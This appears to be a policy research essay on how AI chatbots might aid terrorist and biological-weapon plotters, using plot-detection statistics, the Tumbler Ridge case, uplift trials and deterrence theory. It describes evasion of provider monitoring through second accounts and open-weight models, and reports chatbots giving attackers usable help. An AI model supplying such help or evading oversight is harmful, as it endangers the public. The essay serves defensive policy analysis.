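Suppose each helper has a 10% chance of exposing a plot before the attack, and that each helper's chance is independent of the others'. With *n* helpers, the chance that at least one exposes it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 10% for one helper, 27% for three, 41% for five and 65% for ten.

Trying to recruit accomplices can expose a plot before anyone joins. Suppose one specialist in ten would agree to help, and one in five of those who refuse would tell the police. A plotter who kept asking would have about a 64% chance of being reported before finding a willing specialist.

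Real helpers' decisions to talk are linked because friends, relatives and cult members share loyalties. Some groups contain nobody who would talk, and others contain several people who might. If helpers in half of all groups never talk, and those in the other half each have a 20% chance of talking, the average chance per helper is 10%. Helpers would then expose 34% of plots with five helpers, compared with 41% if each helper independently had a 10% chance of talking. Each member can also add more risk in a larger group, because an investigator might notice contact between any two members. Three people form three pairs, and ten people form 45.

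American plots with more participants have succeeded more often, contrary to the simple pattern that this arithmetic suggests. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) examines 504 terrorist plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015. About 50% of plots with one participant succeeded at least partly, compared with 61% of those with two or three and 73% of those with four or more. Extra people seem to have helped more than they hurt, perhaps because they shared the work. But the comparison mixes very different crimes. Environmental extremists, who have mostly damaged property in the United States, account for a quarter of the plots.

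The number of preparatory acts is more relevant to a complicated attack. Plots with two or fewer known acts succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 23.5% for those with more than ten. A biological weapon would take far more than ten. Part of the difference in success rates may come from the records, since prosecutors who charge people over a foiled plot have to document what those people did.

### What lone actors reveal

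A lone actor without accomplices can still disclose the plan to others, which researchers call leakage. Three studies give very different figures for how often this happens. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) found that the attacker had disclosed specific intentions, such as a plan to kill a particular person, in 26% of 55 cases in Europe and North America. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) covers 120 perpetrators in Europe and reports that 21% shared details of a planned attack. *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America* (Hamm and Spaaij, 2015) found that 76% of 45 American lone actors between 2001 and 2013 had broadcast their intent.

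The 76% is much higher mainly because Hamm and Spaaij count hints as well as explicit statements, and include those made only hours before an attack. Such late warnings may be useless. In November 2013 Paul Ciancia sent worrying text messages to his brother on the morning he attacked Los Angeles airport. His father called the police, but officers did not reach Ciancia's flat until about 45 minutes after the shooting began.

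Ellis and colleagues found that 46% of perpetrators leaked something. They divided these cases into 35% that revealed only extreme beliefs, 44% that gave some sign of an intention to act, and 21% that revealed details. These shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of those who leaked. About 10% of all perpetrators therefore revealed details, and about 30% revealed either details or an intention to act. The 30% is close to the third of Schuurman and colleagues' cases who talked about an unspecified attack, so the two studies agree more closely than their best-known figures do.

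Righetti treats the 26% and the 21% as comparable when arguing that at most about 75% of lone actors would get past operational obstacles such as the police. With the corrected figure of 10%, that maximum would be closer to 90%. The argument also holds only if people who leak their plans fail, and often they don't. Of the 55 lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues, 74% carried out an attack, although some of the attacks failed. While preparing, 27% of the 55 were already suspected of involvement in terrorism.

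Schuurman and colleagues favoured cases with plenty of information about the preparations, which may have skewed their sample towards people who talked more than most. However, an FBI study of 52 lone attackers between 1972 and 2015 gives a similar figure. According to HSToday, at least one other person knew about the planning or preparation in a quarter of the cases.

How often attackers reveal their plans also varies with their motive. Hagy's *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (2026) covers 319 people who carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. Those who wanted fame were about three times as likely as others to announce or threaten an attack, and those obsessed with mass violence about seven times as likely. The study also counts livestreams during an attack, which come too late to prevent it. Even so, the result is encouraging for detecting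 would-be mass shooters who want an audience, though less so for detecting someone who wants many people to die and doesn't care who gets the credit. Schuurman and colleagues warn that the few lone actors who keep their plans secret, such as Ted Kaczynski, are among the most dangerous.

### Why lone actors last longer

*Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) found that lone actors went more than 1,900 days on average between their first preparatory act and their arrest, about five times the 370-day average for groups. Lone actors also left fewer traces, as investigators recorded about 2.5 preparatory acts per lone-actor incident and 8.4 per group incident. Many of the group acts were meetings, which gave the police a chance to infiltrate.

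The 1,900 days are the average time until arrest, which can include years after an attack or between attacks, so they do not mean five years of undetected planning. Smith and colleagues found no difference in how long lone actors and groups spent planning. Their data contain only about 19 lone actors, so one serial bomber with a career as long as Kaczynski's 17 years would add more than 300 days to the average. A few such people can't explain the whole difference, because, according to Righetti, about 80% of lone actors lasted more than a year before arrest, compared with half of group members.

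Working alone therefore seems to delay arrest, but it does not make an attack more likely to succeed. A serial bomber's attacks also give the police a reason to search, which they would lack for someone who spent years on a biological weapon without attacking anyone.

### Can AI replace an accomplice?

In the past, a plotter who lacked scientific knowledge often had to find someone who had it. Benoyendra Chandra Pandey, for instance, needed a doctor to grow the plague bacteria that killed his brother. Righetti describes two kinds of future AI that could provide some of this help: a "lab coach" that teaches technical skills and an "ops coach" that helps with planning. In the first example above, replacing one of three helpers with AI would cut the chance of exposure from 27% to 19%. If a plotter had only one helper, replacing that person would eliminate the risk of exposure by a helper, and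 the plotter would also avoid asking specialists who might refuse and call the police.

The argument is strongest for plots that lack only knowledge. A chatbot can explain a method, but it can't provide money, materials or physical help. Schuurman and colleagues found that 29% of lone actors had help with their preparations and 16% with planning, so most had no known helper for AI to replace. Not all of the help they did receive was technical.

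Many of the people who hear about plots now would still hear about them if attackers used AI. In Ellis and colleagues' examples, one perpetrator told an ex-girlfriend, another told his parents, and a third told someone he was trying to recruit. AI might make the recruiting conversation unnecessary, but it would not prevent the other two unless the attacker confided in a chatbot instead, as Jaswant Singh Chail seems to have done.

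The main reply to the accomplice argument is that conversations with a company's chatbot leave records. Software can scan these for signs of violence, staff can read the conversations it flags, and the company can call the police. Researchers probably know about many of the plots in ICCT's set of AI-assisted cases partly because of such records. A human accomplice may stay silent out of loyalty or fear, which do not affect a software scan. But a record can help prevent an attack only if someone recognises the danger and acts in time.

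### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She had described gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Israel National News. Fortune (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Some wanted to, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI did ban the account.

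OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It told reporters that it had not found credible or imminent planning, according to AJC (2026). Eight months after OpenAI flagged the account, the teenager, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the attack.

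The attacker kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which OpenAI's vice president of global policy disclosed in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but the company found this account only after her name became public.

Later reports made the conversations look worse. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) adds an allegation that the chatbot took part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If those conversations came after the ban, the failure to find the second account may have mattered more than the decision in June. The allegations call for some caution because, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the Mother Jones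 article that first reported the chats in September did not describe its sources.

Nobody can know whether a report to the police in June would have prevented the attack. Local officers had already visited the teenager's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. News of her conversations might have led them to act again, or they might have added it to a file of existing concerns. As in the anthrax case, different people knew of different warning signs.

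### What changed afterwards

OpenAI said it had begun revising its rules for contacting the police months before O'Leary's letter. The company can now identify a possible risk of imminent violence even if a user hasn't mentioned all of a target, method and time. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses.

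Canadian ministers threatened to impose changes through new laws on privacy and online harms if OpenAI did not act quickly, according to The Logic. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the police should see it (Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026)). In September British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026)). The family of a girl who was badly hurt in the attack has also sued for negligence, according to DW.

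A contact point speeds up a report that the company has already decided to make, but in June 2025 OpenAI decided not to report. The looser criteria address that decision directly, but they still rely on the company's own judgement. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) argues that Canada should bring chatbots under a planned law on online harms.

### False alarms

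A looser reporting rule catches more attackers but sends the police many more reports about harmless people. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a deadly attack. Software flags 90% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else, and staff read the flagged conversations. Under a strict rule, staff report 80% of the flagged plotters and 1% of the other flagged users. Under a looser rule, they report 95% and 5%.

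| Stage | Plotters | Other people | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 500 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Flagged by software | 90 | 500,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Reported under the strict rule | 72 | 5,000 | 1 in 70 |
| Reported under the looser rule | 86 | 25,000 | 1 in 290 |

The looser rule finds about 14 more plotters and adds 20,000 reports about people who were not planning anything. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do with each report. A quick check of existing records does little harm, but 20,000 home visits would take officers away from other work and frighten many innocent people.

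Reports can be much more useful when combined with other information. Suppose half of the plotters already have a relevant police record, but only 2% of the other people do. Among the people reported under the strict rule, 36 plotters and 100 others would have such a record, so about one in four would be a real plotter. The assumption about plotters is plausible, since 49% of the lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues had contact with the authorities while they were planning or preparing, though often over something unrelated. Being able to combine information is the best argument for telling the police about a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the police knew about the firearms but not about the conversations OpenAI could see, and OpenAI may not have known about the firearms.

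People who want to start an epidemic are much rarer. Righetti's rates imply two or three new attempts a year worldwide. Even if three such people used this chatbot, the strict rule would produce about two correct reports among 5,000 false ones. A filter designed for biological weapons might do better, because few people discuss making them. But students and scientists ask about dangerous viruses for good reasons, so such questions are weak evidence on their own. Schuurman and colleagues recommend looking for signs of both intent and capability. Requiring both would exclude most angry people and most biologists.

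### Privacy and models without a provider

Scanning affects everyone who uses a chatbot, nearly all of whom will never hurt anyone. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and violent thoughts, and a novelist's research can look alarming out of context. If users expect a visit from the police, some will stop discussing violent thoughts with chatbots. The company would then get no warning, and the chatbot could not try to calm them down. Solomon's request would also change the rules after people have spoken, by applying a new standard to conversations up to a year old.

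None of these measures works for an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. No company receives the conversation, so nobody can flag it, ban the user or call the police. The reply to the accomplice argument therefore applies only to people who use a company's service. Known cases can't show how many would-be attackers use such a service, because attackers whose conversations left records are more likely to become known.

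For other plots, detection still depends on physical preparations and what people notice. In one of Ellis and colleagues' cases, relatives found receipts for chemicals, and in another, people saw injuries from experiments with explosives. AI does not remove such signs, but someone has to report them. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis and Pantucci, 2016) notes that the people closest to a potential extremist are often reluctant to intervene. It recommends that governments give the public both a way to report concerns and support in doing so.

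## Whether AI widens the pool or speeds up the already capable

Most people who could make a biological weapon don't want to use one, and most people who want to kill on that scale lack the skill. AI could widen the pool of capable people by teaching those who have the wish but not the skill. Or it could mainly help people who already have much of the skill, so that more of them succeed. The difference matters because experts are rare. Righetti counts about 130 science graduates and 1,300 other people for every biologist with a laboratory doctorate and enough money.

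### Two views of the missing skill

The AI policy researcher Holden Karnofsky worries that future AI models might significantly increase the number of people able to deploy catastrophic weapons, though he wrote in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that even the best models of the time probably could not. This worry starts from the observation, spelled out in Transformer, that people with a motive rarely have deep biological expertise. If AI supplied the expertise, they would no longer need to study for years or persuade a scientist to help. Dario Amodei's fear about malicious but otherwise average people is a version of the same argument.

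Sceptics reply that a lack of instructions was never the main obstacle. CSIS's brief argues that the need for tacit knowledge, laboratories, materials and organisation will still hold terrorists back, and that success in a simulation may not lead to a working weapon. It predicts that AI will make low-level actors modestly more competent but will not dramatically increase sophisticated attacks.

People can doubt that AI would enable novices to carry out an attack and still worry that it would help trained scientists do so. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more concerned about sophisticated actors. They thought a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wanted to cause harm.

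RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disagrees with the sceptics and concludes that models from 2024 could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Its evidence is a set of conversations with three models, whose guidance the researchers judged accurate. This is good evidence about the quality of the advice, but much weaker evidence that a novice could follow it.

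The specialists Righetti interviewed were just as divided. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a known virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources and courses. In an earlier exercise by another research group, twelve experts put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. Righetti estimates 1% for science graduates and 20% for biologists.

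### What each view implies in numbers

Righetti's model can show how much this disagreement matters. The table uses only the terms of his formula that concern attackers, up to the share who would try in a given year. "Operational success" means succeeding outside ideal conditions.

| Group | People × laboratory success × operational success | Capable people | Would try, per million per year | Attempts per 100 years |
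|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 × 20% × 67% | 20,100 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Science graduates | 20 million × 1% × 26% | 52,000 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Everyone else | 200 million × 0.1% × 26% | 52,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 124,100 | | 0.81 |

The 0.8 attempts include only those by people who could complete the work. They exclude the two or three people a year who, at Righetti's rates, would start and almost always fail. Biologists make about three quarters of the 0.8 attempts, although they are only a sixth of the capable people.

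Suppose the sceptics are right and AI helps only the biologists, doubling their laboratory success rate from 20% to 40%. Their attempts then double to 1.2 per 100 years, and the total rises to 1.4.

In Righetti's hypothetical scenario, AI also trains novices, and laboratory success rises to 11% for science graduates and 1% for everyone else. This gives 20 million × 11% × 26% × 0.03 per million, or 1.7 attempts per 100 years, for graduates and 0.5 for everyone else. Righetti also assumes that intent would double in both groups, which doubles both figures.

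| Scenario | Capable people | Biologists' attempts per 100 years | Graduates' attempts | Everyone else's attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI help | 124,000 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| AI helps only biologists | 144,000 | 1.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| AI also trains novices | 1.13 million | 1.21 | 1.72 | 0.52 | 3.4 |
| AI also trains novices, whose intent doubles | 1.13 million | 1.21 | 3.43 | 1.04 | 5.7 |

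Righetti's published results differ slightly because they come from a simulation that draws each value from a range. The simulation gives 89,000 capable people and a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic without further AI help, and 981,000 people and a 1.05% chance with it. If one release in five becomes an epidemic, the first and last totals in the table imply similar annual chances of 0.16% and 1.1%.

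The operational percentages are the least reliable part of the arithmetic. Righetti's results tables label them as the share of people who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but the totals are correct only if the percentages are success rates. His text also says he settled on 50% for novices, while the tables use 26%. With 50%, the last scenario would produce 9.8 attempts per 100 years instead of 5.7.

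Even with the corrected labels, the simulation's estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic with AI help range from 0.15% to almost 13%. The calculations are more useful for comparing the two views than for predicting how many attacks there will be.

### Why the pool grows faster than the attempts

In the third scenario, the number of capable people grows about ninefold but attempts only quadruple, because about 98% of the newly capable people are not biologists. Righetti thinks non-biologists are 10 to 30 times less likely than biologists to try. The average rate of intent among capable people therefore falls from 0.065 to 0.030 per million per year. If novices' intent doubles, attempts rise sevenfold, still less than the growth of the pool.

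The gap depends entirely on the assumption, shared by the experts and forecasters in Righetti's survey, that biologists are the most likely to try. If everyone had the same rate as science graduates, widening the pool would raise attempts from 0.37 to 3.4 per 100 years, exactly in proportion to the pool's growth. Helping only the biologists would raise attempts to 0.43. Anyone who thinks expertise is unrelated to intent should therefore worry almost entirely about novices.

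Even a small improvement in novices' abilities would matter because there are so many novices. With Righetti's original rates of intent, novices would make as many attempts as AI-assisted biologists if about 6% of science graduates, and a tenth of that share of everyone else, could do the laboratory work.

Righetti also treats intent unevenly. He doubles it for novices because AI would improve their chances of success, but leaves it unchanged for biologists, even though their chances also double. Applying the same reasoning to biologists would raise the last total from 5.7 to 6.9.

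Helping experts could also make each attack worse. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI helps find viruses more dangerous than known ones. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but average simulated deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. These averages include many years with no deaths. The result fits Amodei's second worry, that experts could cause destruction on a larger scale than they can today.

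The estimate of 52,000 expected deaths a year assumes that AI trains novices as well as helping biologists. If AI helped only biologists, there would be about a quarter as many attempts and roughly 13,000 expected deaths a year. That is nearly as many as if AI trained novices but did not make the viruses worse. So even if a lack of hands-on skill keeps novices out, AI could still raise the risk a lot by helping a small number of experts do something new.

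### What trials find at each level of skill

The first controlled tests found little uplift. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement over internet access, too small to be statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without AI. These results from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are so old.

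The results of later tests vary by skill. The table draws on *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), and on Transformer.

| Participants | What the test compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 153 novices | Laboratory work with mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone | No significant difference; 5–7% in either group finished the three core tasks |
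| Novices | Eight sets of biosecurity tasks on a computer, with AI or with the internet alone | The AI group was 4.16 times as accurate |
| Expert virologists | Their answers to laboratory troubleshooting questions against those of AI models | Experts scored 22.1% within their own specialities; the leading model scored 43.8% |

The laboratory trial by the non-profit Active Site is the most direct evidence for the sceptics. Participants with AI made modestly more progress on intermediate steps, but they were not significantly more likely to finish. They often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

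The trial is close to the test that Righetti proposes for deciding when AI has become a dangerous teacher. His threshold is a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science graduates who can make a virus in a laboratory within three months. The comparison is loose, because the trial's tasks covered only parts of that work. With about 76 people in each group and so few successes, chance could easily hide a difference of seven or eight points. The trial therefore makes a ten-point gain from those AI models unlikely, but it could have missed a five-point gain. In Righetti's model, a five-point gain would be enough for novices to make about as many attempts as AI-assisted biologists.

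A bigger limitation is that the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. It is good evidence that hands-on skill was still a barrier then, but it cannot show how much of that barrier remains.

The chance of success also depends on time. In the survey behind Righetti's estimates, the typical respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months and 7% after a year. Few would-be attackers last a year, but those who do account for 63% of the predicted successes. AI would therefore widen the pool most by shortening the time needed to succeed.

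The virology test compared OpenAI's o3 with expert virologists but did not measure whether AI help improved the experts' performance. Still, o3 outscored 94% of them, so even specialists could probably learn something from its answers. The result also weakens the claim that troubleshooting knowledge is always tacit. Jasper Götting, whose team at SecureBio produced the test, suspects people call such knowledge tacit partly because no human can hold all the separate facts in mind without years of experience.

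Exercises by Google and Anthropic with newer models gave more support to the idea that AI mainly helps people who are already capable. According to Transformer, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 generally sped up experts' work but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. Novices may spend weeks following a bad suggestion that an expert could spot and ignore.

People between these two levels may gain the most. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions than a complete novice and judge the answers better. An expert from a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while a specialist mostly gains speed and breadth. AI could therefore widen the pool without turning complete beginners into virologists. If it trained the science graduates in Righetti's estimate but did nothing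 for people with less education, there would still be 3.0 attempts per 100 years, compared with 3.4 if it trained everyone.

Automation could eventually make hands-on skill less important. Chan and colleagues describe one experiment in which an AI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully, and another in which an AI-controlled robot performed routine cell work about as well as people did. Both were research demonstrations using specialised equipment that most lone actors do not have. In early 2026, Transformer judged that biological engineering still involved too many complicated steps to automate fully. For now, such systems would be more useful to someone with access to a well-equipped laboratory, such as an insider or a state.

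### Novices and experts in company thresholds

AI companies' safety policies distinguish between helping novices and helping experts. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy has a lower threshold for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and a higher one for models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly had a lower threshold for models that could help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one for models that could substantially help state programmes that already employ experts.

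By early 2026, the companies could no longer confidently say that their models were below the lower threshold. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the protections it uses for models that may have reached the lower threshold, and said the model did not warrant the next level of protection. Anthropic also said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, partly because it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors".

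A model that helped biologists make a known virus, but didn't help novices or produce anything new, could stay below both of OpenAI's thresholds. In Righetti's model, doubling the biologists' success would add 0.6 attempts per 100 years. Training novices would add another 2.0, or 4.3 if their intent doubled. The policies therefore concentrate on the larger danger, which comes from novices, but a company that tested only whether its model helps novices would miss the danger from biologists, which is smaller but may arrive sooner.

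### What Boko Haram used AI for

The most detailed field evidence of a terrorist group using AI concerns conventional weapons. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews of past missions. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

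The weapons they described were mainly explosive devices, along with military equipment the group had captured. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich as saying that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. The interviews do not show that AI gave the group any chemical or biological capability.

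Boko Haram already had fighters, bomb-makers and years of experience when it began using chatbots. ASIS International reports that the group's factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people, who passed answers on to others for use in daily operations. The Islamic State gave one faction laptops, paid subscriptions and advice. This looks much more like AI making an existing organisation more efficient than making novices dangerous. It also fits Chan and colleagues' view that organised groups can turn information into operational capacity because they pool skills and equipment.

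A former fighter's comments to Juelich give some support to the view that AI widens the pool. "Trial and error can kill you," the fighter said, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). "AI gives you accuracy." People usually acquire tacit knowledge through trial and error. If AI cut the number of dangerous failures, less experienced members could learn work that the group once left to a few specialists. But bomb-makers learn quickly whether a device has worked, while someone making a virus may not know for weeks whether or why the work has failed.

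The accounts also have limits as evidence. They come from former members of one movement, who may exaggerate how advanced it was or not know what other units did. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates Juelich's interviews with them mostly to 2023 and 2024, whereas the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. The difference may not matter much, because ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Either way, they are describing how the group used models that are now old.

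JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, is probably doing the same as Boko Haram. DW reports that researchers believe it has used AI to help modify its drones, which would be another case of a capable organisation improving a weapon it already had.

### AI-assisted plots in Europe and North America

Lone attackers are a better test of whether AI widens the pool, because they have no organisation to teach them. ICCT analysed twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped the attackers, focusing on operational uses rather than propaganda. In well-documented attacks in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, attackers who had used AI relied on ordinary weapons: explosives in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, a knife in Pirkkala and guns in Tumbler Ridge.

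The Las Vegas case shows how hard it is to tell the two effects apart. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* reports that police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. AI may have saved the bomber time, but he was a serving US special forces soldier who already knew how to use weapons.

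An Indian case may be closer to the kind of learning that Karnofsky's argument requires. CSIS reports that prosecutors allege in a charge sheet that the main person accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive rocket. Even if this is true, the use of both sources makes it hard to tell what the chatbot added.

Ryan Brobst, a military analyst, argues in Breaking Defense that AI is more likely to make conventional attacks deadlier than to enable CBRN ones. He compares the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which by his count killed five people, with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. The argument is plausible, since many terrorist attacks fail through incompetence. If he is right, AI could widen the pool of people able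 to kill dozens with a bomb well before it does the same for biological weapons.

Safeguards do not reliably stop AI models from helping would-be attackers. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 leading models in 2026 and found that about a third of responses gave usable assistance.

The twelve plots don't show whether AI has produced new attackers. ICCT chose them because the plotters had used AI, so they include nobody who planned a similar attack without it. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will too, even if AI makes no difference to who can carry out an attack. A better test would compare the training of attackers from before and after chatbots became common. If people with no relevant background began completing attacks that used to require specialist skill, that would be good evidence of a wider pool. If attackers had much the same training as earlier ones but prepared more quickly,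 AI would mostly be helping people who were already capable.

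## Deterring and dissuading non-state attackers

Police who arrest a plotter stop one attack. They deter others only if people with similar plans hear about the arrest and decide not to try. A simple inequality describes that decision. A would-be attacker goes ahead if

*p* × *G* − *C* − *q* × *F* > *V*

*G* is what the attacker would gain from a successful attack, in the attacker's own terms, and *p* is the chance of success. *C* is the money, time and effort an attempt would take. *F* is the severity of the punishment and *q* is the chance of suffering it. *V* is the value of the best alternative, which could be a shooting or doing nothing.

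| Policy | Effect on the inequality |
|---|---|
| Harsher or more certain punishment | Raises *F* or *q* |
| Vaccines and early detection of outbreaks | Lower *G*, because fewer people would die |
| Controls on materials, and AI safeguards | Lower *p* and raise *C* |
| Threats against suppliers and financiers | Lower *p* and raise *C*, because help is harder to find |
| Appeals to supporters' moral limits | Lower *G*, because success would cost the group support |
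| Tighter control of guns and explosives | Lowers *V*, which makes CBRN weapons relatively more attractive |

The last effect is probably small, since attackers who couldn't get guns have usually turned to knives.

All of these terms describe what the attacker believes, which may be wrong. A secret vaccine stockpile could save many lives, but it can't discourage an attacker who doesn't know about it.

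Most writing on deterring terrorists concerns bombs and hijackings. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, make the best-known case that deterrence can work, using a comparison much like the one above. They draw on a 2001 paper about CBRN terrorism by Michael Powers, who treats an attack as a long process with many points at which someone might give up. The panel behind the National Academies' *Discouraging Terrorism* was instructed to consider what terrorists value, but decided it would be irresponsible to list those things along with matching threats.

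### Punishment

Trager and Zagorcheva answer three common objections: terrorists are irrational, many are willing to die, and they have no "return address" for retaliation.

Al-Qaeda's letters are good evidence against the first objection. In 2010 one of its senior managers told Osama bin Laden that the group had offered to leave Pakistan alone if Pakistan did the same (*Government Exhibit 421* (2015), from a terrorism trial in New York). The group had also leaked, through intermediaries, that it had huge attacks ready in case Pakistan refused. Deterrence is supposed to work by combining a threat with an offer, so the leaders understood it well enough to practise it. In the same letter, the manager proposed cutting back operations because drone strikes were killing so many commanders.

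Neither step shows that al-Qaeda would have given up its main aim. In a letter from that July (*Government Exhibit 423*, 2015), the same manager said he wanted a truce with Pakistan so that the group could concentrate on the Americans. The bargaining also did not concern CBRN weapons.

Willingness to die is a more serious problem. Suppose an attacker values success at 100 and has no attractive alternative, so *V* is zero. The attacker has a 10% chance of success, counts the effort as a loss of 4, and faces a 50% chance of a punishment that counts as a loss of 10. The expected gain is 10 and the expected loss is 9, so the attacker goes ahead. Doubling the punishment raises the expected loss to 14 and deters the attack.

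Someone who expects to die in the attack may not care about punishment, which leaves only the effort of 4 to weigh against the expected gain. But if defences cut the chance of success to 3%, the expected gain falls below the effort, and even this person has no reason to start. Trager and Zagorcheva similarly argue that people willing to die in an attack that is sure to succeed may be unwilling to start one that could easily achieve nothing.

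Defences that lower an attack's chance of success will not dissuade every attacker. If an apocalyptic believer values success at 1,000, a 3% chance of success is still worth 30, and defences would have to push the chance below 0.4% to dissuade them.

Attackers are much easier to deter before they begin than when they are close to finishing. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing the whole attack is about 3% at the start and 50% before the last stage. If success is worth 100 to the attacker, an expected punishment of just over 3 is enough to deter them at the start, compared with about 50 before the last stage. However, early preparations are also the hardest to detect.

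The difficulty of finding attackers to retaliate against is less serious for an organisation than for an individual, because governments can put a group's political aims further out of reach without finding every member, for instance by helping its opponents. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the Philippines, wanted concessions at home. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that the Philippine government could make some of those concessions and threaten to withdraw them if the group helped al-Qaeda.

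In a 1996 agreement, Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah kept fighting in southern Lebanon, so the agreement limited its violence without ending it. The agreement held fairly well for a decade, until a Hezbollah raid in July 2006 led to war. *Deterring Terrorists* (Bar, 2008) describes how Israelis had long assumed that terrorists could not be deterred, a view that many failures seemed to confirm. The Hezbollah agreement suggests that this view was too broad, at least for a group with something to protect.

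A lone actor usually has no territory or negotiable cause to threaten, so deterrence can rely only on the threat of personal punishment. That threat can still influence someone who wants to live. The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters posed as an Islamist terrorist, presumably to avoid being identified. Such a person might have held back if they had expected investigators to see through the disguise.

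### Denial

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it look likely to fail. It is the only method that Trager and Zagorcheva think could influence every type of terrorist group. It doesn't require knowing who the attacker is or depend on the attacker's fear of death. Even if prison doesn't matter to a suicidal attacker, the prospect of arrest before the attack does, because the attack would then fail.

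Different defences discourage different attackers. Vaccines and early detection make a contagious weapon less attractive to someone who wants millions of deaths. They do little to discourage an extortionist, who needs only a believable threat. Controls on dangerous materials are a bigger obstacle for outsiders than for insiders.

An attacker blocked by one AI model's safeguards can try another model. Zhang describes four layers of protection: training a model to behave safely, restricting how people can use it, monitoring that use, and making society better able to cope with attacks. A developer that releases an open-weight model loses control of the second and third layers, and users can undo the first. In August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Zhang also cites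 an estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. Strong safeguards at a few companies may therefore delay attackers' access to the capability, but not for long. Vaccines, outbreak detection and controls on materials work whichever model the attacker used.

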